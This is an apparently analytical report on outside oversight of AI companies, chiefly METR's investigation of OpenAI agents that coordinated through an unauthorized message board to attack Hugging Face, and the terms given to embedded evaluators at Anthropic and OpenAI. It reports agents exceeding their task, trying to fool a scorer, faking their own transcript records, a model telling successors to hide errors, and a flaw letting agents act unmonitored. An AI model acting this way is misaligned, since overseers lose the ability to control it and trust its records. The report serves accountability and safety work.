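Anthropic may have had good security reasons for every one of these redactions, but redactions of this kind are likely to make a company's security look better than it is. A company can usually publish the strengths of its monitoring safely but has to hide the weaknesses, so even an honest company's public report will tend to have this bias. A reviewer can partly correct it in one sentence, without revealing the weaknesses.

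### Two days at OpenAI that became six

The most detailed outside investigation of an AI incident so far concerned the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had been running its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face together.

OpenAI agreed on July 29 to let outsiders examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI didn't pay METR, but it supplied about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

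OpenAI set the dates, from June 26 to July 13. It said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access that day to Artifactory, the internal software store through which the agents later communicated, and July 13 because it was the date of the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The investigators' evidence supported the explanation for the end date, but checking the explanation for the start date was outside their remit.

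OpenAI had said in a public talk that its agents were already using unauthorized message boards during training in May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13. Both were outside the investigation's scope, as was the question of whether the agents had hacked other targets unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face.

The agreement also limited the investigation to seven questions:

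1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI deployed them internally or only tested them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behavior?

The day before the agreement, METR published its own list of what such an investigation should cover. The first six questions closely match items on that list, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. Three other subjects on METR's list were left out: whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. These three subjects bear most directly on whether something similar will happen again.

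The seventh question could have helped OpenAI by shifting some of the blame to the test, but it was fair. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be hacked in the intended way. METR found that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, which led them to the message board.

The original plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice, and their evidence improved each time.

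| Visit | Agents' transcripts available | What the investigators could conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 285 | Nothing with confidence, because they didn't know how complete the data were |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 | How the agents reasoned about ethics and what kinds of messages they sent, but not how well they coordinated |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 in all | A nearly complete account of the message board, including faked entries in the agents' own records |

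OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. On the second visit, the investigators tested how much this search had missed. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack, and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three of the 15 agents.

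OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the investigators had roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then shared a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first. This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their data. Given the sample size, agents missing from the data are very unlikely to have written more than about 6% of the messages on that board. Because some transcripts had gaps, the investigators estimated that they could see a little over 90% of the board's activity.

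Without the third visit, the report would have been based on less than a third of the evidence. The investigators had asked for broader data on August 3 but offered to publish without it if they could state the limitation. OpenAI initially accepted that offer because collecting the data would take time. It deserves credit for changing its mind after its own check confirmed how much was missing.

### What the investigators couldn't do

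About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased model that OpenAI calls the "highly-persistent internal model". The investigators couldn't query it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the most useful experiments. For example, nobody could rerun the test with solvable tasks to see whether the agents still attacked. The investigators' account of why the agents acted as they did therefore relies mainly on the agents' written reasoning.

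The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset, though they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign that this was false.

Three investigators had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. They couldn't read them all, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents made many mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another didn't make clear that an attempt to slip harmful code into a Hugging Face project was malicious and deceptive.

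GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind the other 5% of the attackers. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but wasn't confident it would have caught them. A second analysis of the same transcripts by another company's model would have been a good check, since two unrelated models are less likely to share biases.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms, which it had agreed to in advance. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased other passages and marked them as paraphrases. Readers have to trust the investigators' interpretation of those passages, and the investigators sometimes weren't sure what the original meant.

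The investigators and OpenAI exchanged drafts and comments until August 24. OpenAI made redactions, and its feedback led to changes in the report's structure, emphasis and tone. METR published the report on August 26, at the same time as OpenAI published its own account, which the investigators hadn't seen.

### What the access revealed

About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attackers wanted to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would also check how they had found the answers to their tasks. They didn't need to steal the answers because they already had a way to work them out. METR's AI agents analyzed 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour and classified 97 as interested in the scorer.

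The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

Agents had tampered with their own transcripts, which is the finding most relevant to future investigations. At least 96 transcripts show an agent running one command when something else had happened, or an output that the command never produced. All the cases that METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler tampering. Evaluators usually worry about a developer altering the records, rather than the AI systems under investigation. A developer could make it harder for agents to do this by keeping a second log on a machine that they can't reach.

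The investigators learned about the faked commands only on their third visit. Their earlier search for deception had missed them.

### Editing with future invitations in mind

In a footnote, the investigators say they knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to examine serious incidents. They say this affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

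This differs slightly from the evaluator's incentive to protect its own access. A group that never expected another invitation might still soften its report if it believed bluntness would make all companies more secretive. Publication rights alone wouldn't remove this motive, but requiring companies to admit investigators after a serious incident would.

The investigators defend the arrangement by pointing out that OpenAI brought them in while its own investigation was still under way, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and raised the rate limit on their use of its models tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. They call the exercise an excellent precedent.

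Critics reply that the team was much too small and the scope much too narrow. They think leaving out the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems was a serious mistake. Some suspect that OpenAI was mainly protecting research secrets about its internal model. Others object to calling the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could stop inviting METR if it disliked the result. One critic wanted outsiders to have the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes and can subpoena evidence.

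The critics are right about the scope. It's harder to believe that the report was a cover-up, because OpenAI helped show that its first set of transcripts was inadequate and then replaced it with a much better one. The published numbers are also damaging, since 700 agents attacking another company looks bad however gently the report describes it. The investigators' concern about future invitations more likely affected the report's tone, its emphasis and which redactions they contested. The report's evidence therefore deserves more weight than its praise for OpenAI.

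### Companies chose the cases

Every evaluation and investigation described here needed a company's consent. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts worry about reviewers' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose them. The companies also decide what gets reviewed. METR lists five reviews of risk reports up to November 2026, all concerning Anthropic.

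As a result, the public knows more about the weaknesses of Anthropic's risk reports than about those of its competitors' reports. This does not mean Anthropic's reports are worse, and if readers conclude that they are, other companies have one more reason to keep reviewers out.

A similar selection affects which incidents outsiders get to investigate. OpenAI invited investigators to study an attack that had a well-known outside victim and that it couldn't have kept secret. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it would have handled an equally serious incident confined to its own network, and the investigation's terms excluded the part of this attack that most resembled such an incident.

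In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such close ties to a client would generally have to step aside.

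Money is a smaller problem. METR runs on donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though the companies provide access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In August 2026, METR said it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could survive financially if a company cut it off.

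Gyges is right that METR has no authority, but an evaluator without authority can still change what a company learns about itself. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts to share with METR found a batch that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

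Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had picked out and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The fourth incident came to light because Anthropic had to assemble its records for an outsider, so its discovery did not depend on how critical METR's eventual report was.

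## Evaluators placed inside AI companies

The transcripts that Anthropic's first search missed were on its own systems, and an evaluator working inside the company might have found them without waiting for staff to assemble a set. This is the main attraction of embedded evaluators, who get a desk, a company laptop and some of an employee's access. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit them, but later offered very different terms.

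### The September pledges

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In the passage Gyges quotes, the evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models during and after training. Amodei said Anthropic would do this whether or not its competitors did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge that day, according to thezvi.

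According to Reuters, Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". Both promises were vague, because employees of an AI company have very different levels of access, and a company that does not change an evaluator's conclusions can still remove the evidence for them.

On September 18, AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard, tried to make the promises more specific in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 researchers had signed it by mid-October, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Under its conditions, an embedded evaluator can't belong to a frontier AI company, do other significant business with one, or take any payment that depends on its findings. Each company should admit several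 organizations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with each other or with company staff. The evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. The conditions also include protection from retaliation.

Three days later, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, made a second argument for embedding evaluators. The paper argues that many risks depend on how a developer uses its models internally, which nobody can test through an outside interface, and that a company can protect its secrets better if evaluators work under its own security controls. It recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

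Google, Meta and xAI have made more general commitments. The open letter cites posts by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI among the industry's calls for embedded evaluators. All three companies signed the White House accord, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But the accord doesn't specify how evaluators should work, so a company can honor it without placing them inside the company. Before signing, Google and Meta had already let METR test internal models for its Frontier Risk Report.

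### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangements on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters describes the system Anthropic is building, which has three levels of access.

In the first tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators can dispute them in public. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier, which has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access.

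Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The arrangement excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

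The architecture is the most debatable exclusion, because a model's design can affect how well its developer can monitor it. For example, a model designed to do more of its reasoning in internal calculations and less in written text would leave less for a monitor to read. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks, since evaluators may also work with its competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when they really matter to an assessment. The METR team also works separately from METR's other staff, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

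METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This is a clear improvement on the August risk report review, which Anthropic could have vetoed.

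### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies the behavior of AI models) and Goodfire (an interpretability company).

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Announced size and duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
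| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not announced |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not announced |

OpenAI had already found the kind of problem Apollo will study. During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behavior from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo will be able to see relevant code, data and training records, including the models' reasoning and the rewards they received, and to query versions of a model saved partway through training. The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but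 has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavorable.

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and examine saved models, transcripts and records from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a broader assessment of the monitoring, but haven't settled its scope.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of Transluce's access in unusual detail. Transluce staff approved by OpenAI will get a handful of models with their raw chain of thought, selected alignment tests and a large number of transcripts. They can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI can refuse, but Transluce will report its requests, any refusals and how those refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

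At least one of the models is for internal use only, and Transluce can't publish any results about it, though the committee will get the complete findings. The restriction is significant because outsiders know least about internal models. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but badly on the internal one, the public would see only the results for the released models.

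### Conversations with staff

Apollo can speak only with authorized employees. OpenAI selects them, though Apollo can suggest people. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that person.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo could check the system's logs for the gap and publish what it found. If the logs were outside its agreed access, it would need an attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't report what the engineer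 said.

The rule is reasonable because an engineer can misremember or know only part of the story. An attestation also puts the company on record, which makes a false statement riskier. But the rule lets OpenAI keep an accurate but embarrassing fact out of a report by refusing to attest to it. Apollo can disclose the refusal, which limits the damage because readers at least know that something is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

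The requirement to involve OpenAI is harder to defend. An embedded evaluator should hear from employees who want to report problems that managers would rather ignore, but those employees will probably stay silent if the evaluator has to tell the company they made contact. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't yet on the approved list.

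### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

On October 14, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published proposals for what embedded evaluators should get. The proposals are a useful standard for both companies, though METR has an obvious interest in broad access.

| | METR's October proposals | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | A broad survey of misalignment | Risks, incidents and company practices | One training run for METR, four claims for Apollo, one set of tests for Transluce |
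| Systems | Code and infrastructure, as for an employee studying similar questions | Tools like those of the internal risk teams, with three excluded categories | Whatever OpenAI agrees for each assessment, without internal Slack |
| Staff | Private interviews | Staff can share information as with a colleague | Apollo can talk to approved staff |
| Publication | Timely | No veto, but redactions in predefined categories | Evaluators control their conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential information |
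| Disclosure of limits | Access limits and redactions made public | METR can describe redactions and dispute them | Apollo and Transluce can explain how limits affected their conclusions |

Anthropic's terms come fairly close to the proposals. OpenAI's differ from them most on scope, and the company acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had wanted. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators examine and sets different terms for each evaluator. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions the article describes also appear in the evaluators' own announcements.

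OpenAI says that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assessment, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for checking important safety claims. Nathan Calvin of Encode considers the four projects reasonable if they are a first step toward broader ones. There is some evidence that they are, since OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

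Even so, OpenAI hasn't yet done what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and it has no reason to understate that access. As thezvi points out, none of the four projects does the first job in Amodei's proposal, which was to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator could confirm that OpenAI's alignment tests are excellent without learning whether managers ignored the results.

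### The dispute over publication

Before either company had published its terms, Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that on October 5, more than three weeks after Amodei's essay, the companies were still asking for strict editorial control. By October 8, Anthropic had apparently softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

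Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It did reserve the right to approve reports by evaluators new to it, as in its first tier. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that it usually redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

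In OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood Research a few months earlier, the two groups couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. They said they expected more openness in future, and the November agreements provide it.

The companies worry that an evaluator could carry secrets to a competitor. Two responses under discussion were to have company employees watch the evaluators at work and to bar evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. Such a ban would be manageable if it covered only individuals, but extending it to organizations would do harm, because METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI and few groups could replace it at either. A ban on organizations would also make it harder to notice that two companies had the same problem.

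### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, which raised doubts about how freely its staff can talk to evaluators. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with that investigation, and they were ostensibly dismissed for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration.

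Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during the week of the dismissal. Balesni asked colleagues why anyone was still negotiating, since Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

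Former employees who have just lost their jobs aren't neutral witnesses, but what these three say about access matches the published terms. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair, because that depends on what the three shared and what they had permission to share. A company is entitled to enforce confidentiality, and it has more reason to when it runs an evaluation program, because more people could leak information.

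But the dismissals could discourage other employees either way. An engineer deciding how much to tell Apollo's team now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with outsiders, and doesn't know exactly what was allowed. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing a clear rule that employees can tell an embedded evaluator anything within the scope of the assessment without risking their jobs.

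### Money and business ties

The nonprofits mostly don't charge for this work. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides equipment and a temporary workspace. METR takes no payment either, but it relies on companies for free use of their models. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's donations allow it to meet the financial part easily. Its operational independence is less clear, because its research requires the latest models from these companies.

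In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, though Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. This is a more difficult case because Accenture is also Anthropic's commercial partner. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help large companies adopt Claude.

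Accenture is so large that its survival hardly depends on Anthropic, so it could pass Anthropic's own test of independence. The open letter's test is stricter because it rules out any other significant business between an evaluator and the company it evaluates. An assessment that made corporate customers nervous about Claude could cost Accenture sales, even if Anthropic never complained. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical" if people are to trust evaluators. Accenture could support both by disclosing how much it earns from work involving Claude and by keeping Faculty's evaluators separate from the people who sell that work.

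Goodfire's position is even less clear. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. thezvi also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire might one day want to revive the sale, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, and it has promised to publish some of what it learns, but its role is more to help OpenAI than to act as a check on it.

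In all these cases, the developer chose its evaluator, just as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors before the reform there. Refusing payment removes one reason to be lenient, but an evaluator still has another if it hopes the developer will give it broader access next year.

### Six people and millions of transcripts

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to spend most of its time just keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents.

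Anthropic's own search for hacking incidents picked out 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. If six evaluators each read 100 transcripts a day, they would get through about 51,000 in four months, or roughly half a percent of the total. Even that pace is generous, given how long some transcripts are.

Evaluators can learn a lot about common problems without reading every transcript. If a model misbehaves in one transcript in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example, and the six could read that many in a week. But the incidents that matter most are likely to be rare. If the model misbehaves in one transcript in a million, they would need a sample of three million for the same chance, which would take them about 20 years to read.

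For these, evaluators need either AI tools, which made many mistakes in the Hugging Face investigation, or a tip from an employee, which could save months of searching. Restrictions on talking to staff therefore hinder a small team more than a large one, as does the lack of access to Slack, where employees may already have discussed the problem.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators station inside the largest banks. A bank knows its own risks better than outsiders do, so regulators put people inside to notice dangerous risk-taking before it hurts the public. Anthropic admits that the comparison isn't perfect.

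The biggest difference is that bank examiners have legal authority. In the United States, they can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its managers. The bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't send them away. METR has only its agreement with Anthropic, and Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority the agreement gives METR. If METR discovered a dangerous training run, it could warn Anthropic's managers and publish its concerns, but couldn't make the company stop the run.

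Bank supervision also operates on a larger scale. Krell notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures established over decades. Rotation matters because people who work beside the same colleagues for years may become reluctant to criticize them. The METR team has no such procedures, and some METR staff already have close social ties to people at AI companies.

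METR has more freedom than bank examiners to publish its findings, since examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential. But a bank regulator can act on a confidential report, while METR has almost no way except publicity to put pressure on a company that ignores its advice. A redaction that would hardly matter in banking could therefore remove most of METR's influence. The FRONTIER Act would move its licensed verifiers closer to the banking model by backing them with fines and emergency orders.

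### First findings

Embedded evaluators have published little so far, and the most concrete results come from pilots that predate the September pledges. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and contain its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

The summer pilot at OpenAI was similar. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person, and both worked with an escort on devices that never left the building. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. Reuters reports that they found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups haven't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report,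 and the public got a broad summary.

These results are good evidence for embedding. At each of two leading companies, one or two people took only a few weeks to find serious weaknesses in systems that no outsider could have tested through a public interface. The companies could also use the findings immediately. But companies are happy to hear about monitoring flaws, since they can fix them and announce the fix. The pilots don't show how either company would respond to a finding it couldn't address quickly, such as evidence that it should delay a profitable model.

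METR has since published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026. Outsiders had previously depended on Anthropic's own figures for this. OpenAI's assessors will take longer, since Transluce was due to start only in early December and Apollo's four months will run into 2027.
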